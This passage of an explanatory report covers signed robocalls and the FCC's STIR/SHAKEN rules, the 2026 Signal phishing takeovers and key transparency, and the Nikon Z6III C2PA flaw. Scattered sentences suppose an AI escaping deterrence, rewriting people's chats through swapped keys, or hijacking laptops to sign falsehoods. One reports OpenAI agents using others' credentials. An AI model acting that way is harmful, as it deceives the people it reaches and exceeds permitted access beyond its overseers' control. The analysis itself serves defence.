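Lingo's signature was genuine, and the recipient's carrier could have verified it without finding anything wrong, but the rating Lingo signed was false. The fraudulent certificate in the Softaculous case was also a signed falsehood. There, Let's Encrypt had run a check, which the attacker defeated by diverting Let's Encrypt's connections, whereas Lingo had not checked the number.

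The FCC probably overstates its case when it argues that if Lingo had known its customer properly, it "would have likely discovered the hoax" and prevented the consequences. Lingo could truthfully have given these calls a B, because it knew Life but didn't know whether Life had the right to use the number. A call with a B still goes through, although the recipient's carrier is more likely to block it or label it as spam. Lingo would have had to listen to the recording to discover the hoax, and it did not handle the other 5,603 calls. Starks made the more modest claim that Lingo could have limited the damage.

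The other failure would have remained even if Lingo had rated every call correctly. The signature covers the number and not the voice, as becomes clear if the number and the voice vary separately:

| Number shown | Voice on the recording | Correct rating from Lingo |
|---|---|---|
| One that Lingo assigned to Life | Kramer's own | A |
| One that Lingo assigned to Life | Clone of Biden's | A |
| A stranger's | Kramer's own | B |
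| A stranger's | Clone of Biden's | B |

In the second row, the call passes every STIR/SHAKEN check but is still deceptive. Few voters know which numbers Biden's campaign uses, so an unfamiliar number with a correct A attestation might have fooled almost as many of them. Some cameras can sign what they record, but STIR/SHAKEN does not sign the speech in a call. In 2024 IBM demonstrated that AI could alter words in a live telephone call. Such a change would leave the signature on the caller's number valid.

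A correct signature helps investigators find out who made a call. An industry group that traces suspicious calls had identified Lingo by 31 January, and on 6 February the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying such traffic and told other carriers that they could block all its calls if it didn't. The primary had already taken place on 23 January, but the risk of being traced and penalized may deter the next consultant. An AI system acting on its own, with no business to lose and nobody to fine, might not be deterred at all, though it would still need a carrier to accept its calls.

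### Signed calls in August 2026

The best monthly figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software and collects data from hundreds of carriers that use it. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls were signed when they reached the recipient's carrier, the highest share since the company began publishing monthly figures in April 2021. Almost half of calls still arrive unsigned five years after the legal deadline, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

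The August report also gives the share of robocalls at each rating. The last column here multiplies the two shares:

| Rating | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this rating | Robocalls per 1,000 calls of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2 |

A call rated C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one rated A. But A is by far the most common rating, so about 39% of the robocalls in the table are rated A, and a filter that let through every call with that rating would miss them. The three ratings cover only 47.5% of calls. Another 7.3% were signed but do not appear under any rating, perhaps because their signatures did not verify. TransNexus doesn't explain the gap.

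The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic gave an A to 71% of their signed calls in August. This figure doesn't show how many of those ratings were false, because an A can be correct for a robocall if the caller has a right to the number.

The FCC's 2026 document includes better evidence from TNS, another company that analyses calls. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers gave an A to 57%. Nobody has a right to use an invalid number, so all of these ratings were wrong. TNS also found in its 2026 report that smaller carriers lag well behind the largest in signing calls. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely showed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The B ratings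 were not necessarily wrong, because a B does not mean that the caller has a right to the number.

Carriers that give false ratings have faced little risk of punishment. To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers, and to get a certificate it needs a token from the system's administrators. The industry body in charge of the tokens told the FCC that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked only the tokens of carriers that failed to pay their fees or report their revenue. It had revoked others after FCC enforcement actions. Some carriers accused of false ratings corrected the problem and kept or regained their tokens.

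### The proposals of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three ratings into its own rules and to specify what a carrier must know before it gives a call an A. For example, a carrier could give an A if it had assigned the number to the customer. It could also rely on a delegate certificate, which the carrier that assigned the number issues to the customer. The customer can show this certificate to any other carrier that puts its calls onto the network. The FCC would not accept a general promise to use only legitimate numbers, and it names Lingo's form as an example of such a promise.

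Delegate certificates would have worked well against the New Hampshire calls. To get an A, Life would have needed a certificate from the carrier that served the household, and that carrier would have had no reason to issue one. Lingo could still have signed the calls with a B. The FCC also asks whether to accept a written agreement listing the specific numbers a customer will use. This would be much weaker, since a dishonest customer could list a stranger's number.

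Other proposals concern the carriers' duty to vet one another. A call often passes through several companies, and the FCC believes that some of them neglect even basic checks because they want the business. One analysis it cites attributes 80% of illegal calls to just 25 carriers, out of nearly 11,000 that have registered with the FCC. Under the proposals, each carrier would have five duties towards any company that sends it calls directly:

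- collect information about the company's owners, finances, address and services
- review its compliance with FCC rules
- verify what it has said about itself
- monitor its calls
- refuse or end service if the company appears not to be genuine or is likely to transmit illegal calls

Capable AI would undermine some of the verification steps. Carriers would look for websites full of spelling mistakes, which a language model rarely makes, and for staff photographs that an AI may have generated. They would also have to speak to at least one of the company's owners or managers, but an AI with a cloned voice can hold a conversation. The forged papers in the LACNIC case got past a similar check without any known help from AI. It would be harder to fake a physical office, a traceable bank account or a clean record with the group that traces calls, although a human accomplice could supply some of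 these. A delegate certificate doesn't depend on how convincing the applicant is, provided the issuing carrier knows who holds the number.

The FCC also wants to stop carriers from accepting unsigned calls over SIP. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this would apply at every point on a call's route. Callers could then avoid the check by leaving out the signature only where the route uses older equipment. But carriers would block a great many legitimate calls if they enforced the rule before those calls were being signed.

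None of these proposals had become a final rule by early December 2026. In September, 49 attorneys general urged the FCC to strengthen the vetting requirements (Eastwood, 2026, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Pushing Federal Government to Strengthen*). Even if the FCC adopts the vetting rules soon, they would not take effect until at least a year after publication.

Meanwhile, the FCC is enforcing its existing rules. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November the FCC ordered American carriers to stop accepting traffic from eight companies that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls. But in October, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), it was also considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on automated political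 calls, including those with AI-generated voices. Such a call could still get an A under the stricter standards proposed in May, whatever the voice said, if it came from a number the caller had a right to use.

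## The Signal account takeovers of 2026: real accounts in the wrong hands

Telephone callers don't sign their calls, so the person who answers has to rely on a carrier to vouch for the call. Messaging apps such as Signal offer stronger protection because they keep the keys on each user's own phone and authenticate every message there. In 2026 phishers got around this protection without breaking it, by tricking people into giving them access to thousands of accounts on Signal and similar apps. They wrote to some of the victims' contacts from those accounts.

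### Encryption from phone to phone

Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Suppose Lena and Neal both use Signal. When Lena signs up, the app creates a key pair, keeps the private key on the phone and sends the public key to Signal, which runs a directory of its users' public keys. When Neal writes to Lena, Neal's phone gets Lena's public key from the directory and uses it with Neal's private key to encrypt the message. Signal's servers carry the message but can't read it.

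Lena's phone can also check that the message came unaltered from the holder of Neal's key, so this is an authenticated channel. Signal does this check with a secret that the two phones share, not a digital signature. Lena can therefore be sure that the message is genuine but can't prove it to anyone else.

The directory is the weak point. If an intruder replaced both friends' keys there with their own, each phone would encrypt its messages to the intruder, who could read them, change them and pass them on. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who changes the place or time of a coffee date, so that one friend waits in vain and neither knows why. This position would be ideal for an AI that wanted to rewrite people's conversations, because neither phone would show an error. Yen, who works at Signal, considers the attack very unlikely. It would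 take either a privileged insider or an outsider who could get past the security of major cloud providers.

For years Signal's defence was the safety number, a long number the app computes from both people's keys. If Lena and Neal see the same number, nobody has swapped their keys. They can compare it by scanning a QR code when they meet, or over another channel they trust, though few people seem to do this.

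Another drawback, noted in Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, is that a comparison only covers the keys in use at the time. If Lena sets up Signal on a new phone without transferring the account properly, the keys change, and everyone Lena writes to sees a notice that the safety number has changed. The same notice would appear if an intruder had swapped the key.

### How the attackers got in

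On 20 March, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in the public notice *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that hackers associated with Russian intelligence had gained access to thousands of individual accounts around the world. The targets included current and former American officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists. The phishers had not broken the encryption or the apps themselves, and they had not tampered with the directory.

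The attackers used two methods. In the first, an account with a name like "Signal Support" warned the target of suspicious activity and asked for a verification code, a PIN or both. The attackers had requested a genuine code from Signal, which reached the target by text message and made the warning seem credible. In the second, the target scanned a QR code or followed a link that was supposed to open a group chat but instead linked the attackers' device to the account. Signal offers device linking so that people can also use their accounts on a laptop or tablet.

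BfV and BSI's *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), a February warning from Germany's domestic intelligence service and its cybersecurity office, describes the consequences of each:

| | Account takeover | Linked device |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner keep access? | No | Yes |
| Which messages can the attackers read? | New ones | New ones and those of the past 45 days |
| Can they write in the owner's name? | Yes | Yes |
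| What does the owner notice? | The app reports that the phone is no longer registered | Usually nothing at first, though the settings list the extra device |

In Germany the campaign peaked in April. The best-known victim was Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, according to Bernhard (2026), in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*. German media reported that two government ministers had also fallen for it. The authorities told parliament they had learned of the attacks in January. But a member of parliament targeted in late 2025 may have told them earlier, according to Reuter (2026), in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*.

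The published counts measure different things. In January, researchers at Amnesty International saw more than 13,700 phone numbers in the attackers' database, but these belonged to targets, many of whom may never have replied. SecurityWeek's *Germany Suspects Russia Is Behind Signal Phishing That Targeted Top Officials* cites a *Der Spiegel* report, based on government sources, that the attackers got into about 300 accounts in German politics. The FBI's figure of "thousands" is worldwide and covers more than one app. Nobody has published a success rate, and it can't be calculated from these figures.

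The evidence that Russia was responsible is fairly strong, though the public evidence is circumstantial. The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), published in June, named officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and others working for the Russian military. Dutch intelligence had already blamed Russian state hackers. Neither published its evidence. Reporters at the German newsroom CORRECTIV traced the attack on Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, to a Russian hosting company and a Russian phishing program. Bernhard and Hock say in *Signal Phishing Attack* that they found no direct evidence of state involvement. Moscow has repeatedly denied spying on other countries.

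The phishing program, called Defisher, had been on sale in Russian hacker forums for $690, while some organisations pay several million euros for a single unknown flaw in widely used software. The FBI and Signal both say that the encryption held, and this price difference is another reason to believe it. If Russian intelligence could read Signal messages in transit, it would have had less need to trick people out of their codes one by one.

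### Why the stolen accounts look genuine

After taking over Freytag von Loringhoven's account, the attackers used it to send some of his contacts an invitation to a WhatsApp channel, with a link that led to another phishing site. The cryptographic checks on the contacts' phones gave no basis for rejecting the message, because it came from his account and was authenticated with the keys then assigned to it.

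When an attacker links a device to the victim's account, the device receives a copy of the key that identifies the account, so the key and the safety number stay the same. A full takeover is more visible because registering the account on another phone creates a new key. The victim's contacts may see a notice that the safety number or the phone number has changed. The BfV's guide for victims, *Phishing via Messenger-Dienste insbesondere Signal* (2026), lists both notices as warning signs, but they also appear when someone buys a new phone or changes carrier.

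The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) describes other signs. If a person appears twice in a group's member list, one entry may be the stolen account and the other the account its owner created afterwards. Attackers sometimes rename a stolen account "Deleted account" so that the group ignores it. Signal notifies the group when a member changes their name but not when a member deletes their account, so a notice that someone is now called "Deleted account" reveals the attack.

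A victim of a full takeover also can't revoke the account. In a letter to members of parliament on 6 May, the BfV's president told victims to ask Signal to delete it (Selen (2026), in *Sensibilisierung bezüglich andauernder Phishing-Angriffe über Messenger-Dienste wie Signal*). Two days later the BfV wrote in an updated version of its guide that Signal can't do this. In the Softaculous case, Let's Encrypt could revoke the false certificate, although too late for some. A victim on Signal has to reach every contact by other means and ask them to block the old account.

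Selen's letter describes the campaign as spreading "exponentially", because the attackers use each victim's contacts to find new targets. As a hypothetical example, if the attackers write to 200 contacts from every stolen account and one in 100 falls for it, each account leads to two more. Starting from one account, the tenth round alone would bring in 1,024. If only one in 250 falls for it, every five accounts lead to four more, and the campaign dies out.

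None of the official notices says that the attackers used AI, but slightly better messages could decide which of these two things happens. A language model with 45 days of someone's conversations could imitate their style and refer to things that only their friends know, and it could keep up thousands of such conversations at once. An AI might not need phishing to gain access, since OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials in July 2026. The published reports mention only spying and further phishing, but the same access would let an attacker give a minister's staff a false instruction or quietly turn two colleagues against each other.

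### A public log of keys

On 11 August 2026 Signal introduced automatic key verification, an additional check alongside safety numbers that doesn't require two people to meet or use a second channel. It relies on key transparency, a public, auditable log of which keys a messaging service has assigned to which accounts. In Yen's description, it works like this:

1. When someone registers, re-creates an account or changes their phone number or username, Signal adds an entry to the end of the log. It never removes or edits an old entry.
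2. With each entry, Signal also publishes a new edition of an index, so that an app can find a person without reading the whole log.
3. Lena's app regularly looks up Lena's own entry and checks that the key there is the right one.
4. If Neal asks for it, Neal's app looks up Lena's entry and compares it with the key it is using for Lena.
5. Outside auditors check that every new edition keeps everything in the previous one, and sign the result. Both apps check these signatures.

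The auditors don't learn who uses Signal, because the log contains only scrambled versions of phone numbers, usernames and keys.

Each lookup halves the part of the log that Neal's app has left to search. Suppose the log has 16 entries and Lena's is number 11. The app first checks the index as it stood after entry 8. Lena isn't in it, so her entry must come later. The index after entry 12 includes her, the one after entry 10 doesn't, and the one after entry 11 does, so the app has found her entry in four lookups. Each further lookup doubles the number of entries the app can search, so 30 lookups are enough for a log of a billion.

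Lena's app takes the same path through the log, so it inspects the same entries as Neal's. If an intruder adds a false key for Lena as entry 17, both apps will find it. (The real index contains extra information so that apps can find later changes too.) Neal's app can't distinguish the false key from one for a new phone, but Lena's app can detect that the key isn't its own.

The intruder might put the correct key back before Lena's app next checks. That would leave two extra entries in the log, and Yen says Neal should also keep checking, because an unexplained key change is itself a clue. The system guarantees only that Lena and Neal will find out eventually, which may be too late if the altered message was about a meeting that afternoon.

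The verification is also only partly automatic. Lena's app checks her own log entry automatically, but Neal has to open her profile and tap a button to check her key. An intruder could therefore give Neal a false key and leave the correct one in the log. Lena's app would find nothing wrong, and Neal would discover the swap only if he tapped the button.

### Two auditors or three

An intruder who controlled Signal's servers could try to keep two logs, and show Lena the one with the correct key and show Neal the one with the false key. This is called a split view. Each log would be internally consistent, so both apps' checks would succeed.

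The auditors are there to prevent this. Signal builds a tree of hashes from the log by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top. Changing any entry changes the top hash, so an auditor who signs it vouches for the whole log. The auditors promise to sign only one version of the log's history, so if Lena and Neal have different logs, at least one of the logs will lack a valid signature.

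Sources count the auditors differently. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* lists two, the internet company Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits, and Signal names the same two. Trail of Bits describes itself as one of three, the third being Signal itself. The app requires all three signatures, but counting only the two outside auditors is more useful because an intruder who had taken over Signal might also be able to produce Signal's signature. To maintain a split view, the intruder would still have to corrupt both outside auditors.

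The app accepts signatures up to seven days old, so Trail of Bits estimates that a fully malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before apps began to show warnings. A week is long enough to do a lot of harm in one conversation, but not to manipulate people unnoticed for months. However, someone who saw the warning during a real attack might reasonably ignore it. It says that automatic key verification is "currently unavailable for your device", which can also happen because a phone has the wrong date or an old number for a contact, according to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*.

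WhatsApp has a similar log. It publishes numbered versions of its key directory, each with the hash of the one before. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that Cloudflare has checked since September 2024 that there is only one version with each number and that each follows correctly from the last. Anyone can repeat the check because the proofs are public. Cloudflare signs its results with a scheme based on Curve25519, one of the elliptic curves that came under suspicion in December, so it may soon have to replace its signing key.

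Apple relies more on users' own devices. Phones check parts of the log themselves and include hashes of it in the encrypted part of a small share of messages. If Lena's and Neal's phones have different logs, the phones can detect this when the two friends message each other. Apple's system also checks contacts' keys automatically if both people have turned the feature on. Apple aimed for warnings that are rare and accurate, unlike Signal's vague message. However, it launched the system with only an internal auditor, explaining that the log received more than two billion entries a week, about as many as the largest logs of web certificates had collected in four years.

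A proposal from Graz would add Apple's kind of comparison to Signal. In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) argue that relying on a few auditors is risky because they could be pressured or hacked, or could stop checking. In their design, phones attach a 119-byte summary of the log to some ordinary messages. To hide a split view, an intruder would then have to keep the victim's messages from ever reaching anyone with the other log. In a simulation with 12,000 users, the phones had evidence of a split view after about five minutes, although only 20% of users took part and about 5% of messages carried the summary. Real networks of friends may behave differently from simulated ones, but the method seems to add little enough overhead to use alongside the auditors. It doesn't immediately catch a split that begins when someone first registers.

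### What the log would have stopped

Yen acknowledges that Signal's key transparency "does not verify the identity of the user who controls a particular phone number". The log connects a key with a number, but it doesn't show whether the person holding the phone is Lena. Yen also says that key transparency would not detect an attacker who had taken full control of Lena's account.

The campaign peaked before the feature existed. The next table shows what the feature would have done if it had arrived in time:

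| Event | Reported in the 2026 campaign? | Effect of automatic key verification |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder swaps a key in Signal's directory | No | Exposes the swap once the right app checks |
| A stranger calls an account "Signal Support" | Yes | None, because the key does belong to that account |
| Attackers register a victim's account on their own phone | Yes | The log records their key as the account's new key |
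| Attackers link a device to the account | Yes | None, because the owner approved the device |
| Attackers obtain the key to a victim's backup | Yes, by June | None, because they download old messages and don't swap a key |
| Attackers write to the victim's contacts | Yes | The chat may be marked "Encryption verified" |

So the feature would have stopped none of the reported attacks, and in the last case it might have reassured the recipient. If the attackers had moved the account to another phone number, the check would have become unavailable, because the contacts' phones would still have had the old number. But the check also becomes unavailable when a user changes number for ordinary reasons, and Signal tells users that a missing verification does not mean someone has compromised the chat. The check is also unavailable for people who know each other only by username, which many users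 choose for privacy.

The feature wasn't meant to stop this campaign, though, and it could be more useful against a capable AI than against these phishers. An AI that broke into Signal's servers could otherwise swap keys for millions of people and rewrite their conversations without first deceiving any of them. The log would put the AI at risk of exposure whenever somebody's app checked it. The AI would have to go back to stealing accounts, which works only if each victim makes a mistake. Judging by the invented numbers above, that is a smaller obstacle if the AI writes persuasively.

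Stolen backup keys are harder to recover from than stolen codes. Signal users can store an encrypted backup of their messages, protected by a recovery key. By June the fake support accounts had started asking for this key, which opens old conversations as well as new ones. NL Times' *Russian hackers use phishing to get access to message backups* (2026) reports that Dutch intelligence had seen the same tactic. The FBI and CISA warn that a stolen key still works after the victim opens a new account with the same number, so the victim has to generate a new key. The new key doesn't protect any backup the attackers have already downloaded.

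### Warnings about unverified names

Signal's other changes address the deception more directly. In May its president, Meredith Whittaker, told *Der Spiegel* that users could no longer accept an unknown contact with a single tap, and would always see a warning first. Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* describes the changes, which include a "Name not verified" label and an explanation that people on Signal can choose any name. The app also shows when a stranger has no groups in common with the user, according to CyberInsider's *Signal rolls out new protections against impersonation attacks*. Signal tells users that it will never contact them in a chat they can reply to, and that it has no security bots.

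These labels address the false "Signal Support" when the deception starts, before the target has given anything away. Nobody has published figures on whether the labels work. Selen reported that the attackers adapted as soon as the first warnings became public, rewriting their opening messages to get around what people had just learned.

With Signal's registration lock turned on, nobody can register the account on another phone without the owner's PIN, even if they have the code from the text message. According to the BfV's guide, that code alone is often enough for a takeover, so the lock would protect people who give away only the code. It doesn't help someone who also types in the PIN, which the fake support account usually requests.

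The labels do much less against a message from a friend's stolen account. The recipient accepted that contact long ago, knows the name and may share several groups with the account. The German and Dutch agencies advise people to check with the friend through another channel, such as the telephone. This is sound for the same reason as APNIC's advice to call a company's registered number. The attackers control the Signal account, but a call to the friend's usual number should still reach the friend. The check only works if something about the message makes the recipient suspicious enough to call.

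Shutting down the attackers' websites hasn't ended the campaign either. The FBI announced in late June that it had seized 26 web addresses, and the US government offers up to $10 million for information about the people behind them. In October a French lawyer received a Signal message that seemed to come from a good friend he often discussed politics with. *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) reports that about half a dozen journalists got one in November in the name of a German colleague. The message asked for their views on the choice of European negotiators for the Ukraine talks and included what looked like a link to a video call.

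The link was designed to connect a new device to the target's account on Telegram, another messaging app. Forensic analysts who examined the French and German messages for CORRECTIV found that both used the same servers and the same custom-made program. A "Name not verified" label could expose such a message if it came from a new account using someone else's name, but not if it came from the friend's real account. By late November it was still unclear whether any of these attempts had succeeded.

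## The Nikon certificate revocation of 2025: a genuine signature on a false photograph

When a friend sends a photograph over Signal, the recipient's phone can check that it came unaltered from the friend's account, but not where the friend got it. Some cameras now sign photographs as they take them, so that the file can carry evidence of its origin. In September 2025 a photographer showed that one of these cameras, the Nikon Z6III, would sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked every certificate issued for it, but some verification tools continued to accept the pictures.

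### What a manifest records

The Z6III follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and Sony. The standard attaches a signed history, called a manifest, to a photograph, video or sound recording. Suppose Lena photographs a flooded bridge for a newspaper. The manifest might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
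| Claims | Taken with a Z6III on 3 September 2025 at 10:15 by Lena |
| Hash | A number computed from the image file |
| Signature | Made with the private key that matches the camera's certificate |
| Timestamp (optional) | An outside authority's signed statement of the time of signing |

The claims in this example come from *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of Nikon's manual for the camera. The photographer must first load a certificate onto the camera.

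The newspaper's software checks the file in three steps:

1. It verifies the manifest's signature with the public key in the certificate.
2. It checks that the certificate is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.
3. It hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

If someone has painted a car out of the picture, the third step fails. Lena can still crop the photograph in a program that supports C2PA, because the program can add a signed record of the crop.

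None of these steps tests whether the claims are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a signer can put arbitrary claims in a manifest, so trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Still, a manifest is much better evidence than the Exif data in which most cameras store the date and settings, because Exif data is unsigned and anyone can edit it.

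### Watermarks and fingerprints

Two other methods don't depend on anything attached to the file. One is an invisible watermark, a pattern that software hides by slightly changing the pixels or sound. A matching detector can read it, even from an altered copy. Several AI companies watermark the images their models generate.

To fingerprint an image, software computes a short number, called a "soft" hash, from the image's general appearance and looks for it in a database of known images. This adds nothing to the file. Unlike the hashes in earlier sections, a soft hash is meant to stay the same after small changes to the image.

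| | Signed manifest | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information? | Attached to the file | In the pixels or sound | In a separate database |
| Does it survive recompression? | No, the hash stops matching | Often | Often |
| What does a match show? | Someone with this key signed exactly this content and these claims | The file contains a known pattern | The file looks like a known one |
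| What is the main weakness? | Anyone can remove it | Skilled attackers can remove or forge it | Different images can match, so a person should check |

Only the manifest is cryptographic provenance in the strict sense. The other two can help someone find a manifest that has gone missing.

### The photograph taken with the lens cap on

Nikon added signing to the Z6III on 27 August 2025 with version 2.00 of the camera's firmware, its built-in software. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it.

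Horshack owned two Z6III cameras and had turned on signing in only one. With the other, Horshack photographed a screen showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved the memory card to the signing camera. The Z6III can blend several exposures into one picture, and it accepts a file from the card as the first exposure. Horshack chose the unsigned picture and took the second exposure with the lens cap on. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that the camera signed the result. The online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, then accepted it.

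The camera that signed the image had photographed only the inside of its own lens cap. Horshack stressed in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) that the cryptography was unbroken. The signature was genuine and the hash matched. The fault was that the camera signed a picture without checking where it came from, much as Lingo vouched for a telephone number it had not checked.

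Horshack's first picture was a photograph of a screen, which a careful viewer might recognise as such. Later in September, Horshack converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's file format, and the camera signed that too. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* shows the picture, which lost most of its colour in the conversion. Horshack attributed the loss to a shortcut in the conversion software, not to a limit of the method.

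Young and colleagues argue that a camera's signatures deserve high confidence only if it has a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the key and assembles the manifest. An enclave would make it harder to steal a key or replace the signing software, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Horshack, who did neither. It would have received the blended picture from the camera's normal software and signed it, unless it also checked the source of each exposure. PetaPixel suggested more simply that the camera could either refuse to blend unsigned pictures or refuse to sign any multiple exposure.

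### Why revoked certificates still passed

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension kept new customers from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could still sign. It lost the certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. A photographer who wanted to keep signing false pictures could leave the camera offline.

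Later that month Nikon told users that it was revoking all the certificates it had issued. Revocation doesn't change files already signed, so a verification tool has to check whether the certificate is still valid. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that C2PA's software could do this check, but the available tools didn't do it by default. The false pictures failed verification when Horshack forced the check, but still passed without it. Horshack asked the developers of one such tool to make the check standard, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

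heise online's *Photo news* adds that Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras. The column also doubts that C2PA had planned for any global recall of certificates. It thinks the actual damage was probably small, because few people used the system yet. That seems right, and nobody has reported a false news photograph with a Z6III signature.

The revocation also deprived honest photographers of their evidence. Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance." The fault had been present since the service started, so trusted timestamps could not identify pictures taken before the fault. They could have done so if a later firmware version had introduced it.

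Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed. On 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled. The camera's next firmware version came out in October, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists several fixes for burst photography but nothing about C2PA. More than a year after the suspension, there is no sign that Nikon has turned the service back on.

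### Twenty combinations out of sixty

Young and colleagues asked how much a verifier could conclude if a company used manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the company creates and signs the file in a secure data centre and keeps a copy of the manifest. The watermark contains a reference number for that copy, and the fingerprint database also points to the copy.

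Young and colleagues then listed what a verifier might find after errors and attacks. The manifest can be present with a matching hash, present with a mismatched hash, or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results. That would make 75 combinations if every result could occur with every other, but they count 60 as possible.

Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence that the file is exactly what the company signed. All 20 reach it in one of two ways:

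- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches.
- The watermark leads to the stored manifest, and the hash in it matches the file.

Neither a fingerprint nor a watermark is enough for high confidence on its own. A fingerprint shows only that two files look alike, and a watermark can survive edits that change the meaning of a picture. In both cases that reach high confidence, the hash and the signature provide it.

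This doesn't mean that a third of real files would pass, because the 60 combinations are not equally likely. Young and colleagues also note that most files will produce no result until more companies sign their media.

The security of a signature also depends on the device that makes it. In a data centre, professional administrators protect the signing software and the keys. On an ordinary personal computer, anyone with administrator rights can replace the software or get it to use the key for something else. An AI that had taken over someone's laptop could therefore sign false claims in the owner's name, and could also change the result when the owner checked somebody else's picture. These are endpoint attacks, like the ones on Signal accounts. Android phones and iPhones resist tampering better, because they can detect some kinds of it and report whether the expected program is running.

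C2PA has begun to deal with this in version 2.3 of its standard, from which point a certificate can indicate how well the device protects its signing process. A verifier could then treat a signature from a data centre differently from one made on an old laptop. How to explain the difference to the public is still undecided.

### Making real photographs look synthetic

Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker clues to forensic investigators, partly because of the "reversal attack", which makes a real file look synthetic or a synthetic one look real.

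Suppose Lena's photograph shows a mayor taking an envelope from a builder. An opponent of the newspaper uses an AI editing program to change a small patch of sky. The program accurately records that an AI tool modified the picture, and every signature is valid. If a social media site shortens this record to "AI-generated", many viewers will dismiss the whole scene, although the mayor and the envelope are real.

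The remedy is to show more of the record. If the site displays a small copy of the original and marks the edited area, viewers can see that only the sky changed. This works for Lena's picture, but only if viewers look closely and judge for themselves, which few people scrolling through a feed will do.

In the opposite attack, someone removes the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated picture and attaches a new manifest saying a camera took it. Young and colleagues imagine the attacker signing this manifest with a certificate stolen from a device. The defence is to remove the certificate from the trusted list as soon as someone reports the theft. Horshack achieved the same result with the pug picture without stealing a certificate, and the pictures that still passed verification after Nikon's revocation show how this defence can fail in practice.

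AI detectors, which estimate whether a picture is synthetic without needing a mark, can also be used to discredit real photographs. Someone can have an image generator make a near copy of a real photograph, which a detector will correctly call synthetic, and then present that result as if it were about the original. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against this.

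They would keep using detectors. They estimate that Microsoft's own are right about 95% of the time on undisguised pictures from known generators, but they cite research in which deliberate attacks reduced some detectors' success at finding fakes to below 30%. They also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more harm.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

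A manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues produced AI-generated images with valid manifests that described only a human edit. The images' pixels also contained a watermark identifying them as AI-generated. The images passed both checks when each was run separately.

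This required no attack on the cryptography. The C2PA standard doesn't require a signer to declare that an AI made the picture, and an editing program doesn't have to look for a watermark before it signs. So the contradiction can arise innocently when someone edits an AI-generated picture in a program that records only the edit.

Nemecek and colleagues gave the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker the same AI-generated picture with an honest manifest and with a misleading one. With the honest manifest, the checker reported that AI had generated the picture. With the misleading one, it described a human edit and did not mention AI. It did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. They expect that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning.

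Their remedy is to run both checks and compare the answers. The last column shows how many images they tested in each situation:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Conclusion | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way | 500 |
| No | Yes | The watermark suggests AI | 500 |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence | 0 |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree | 500 |
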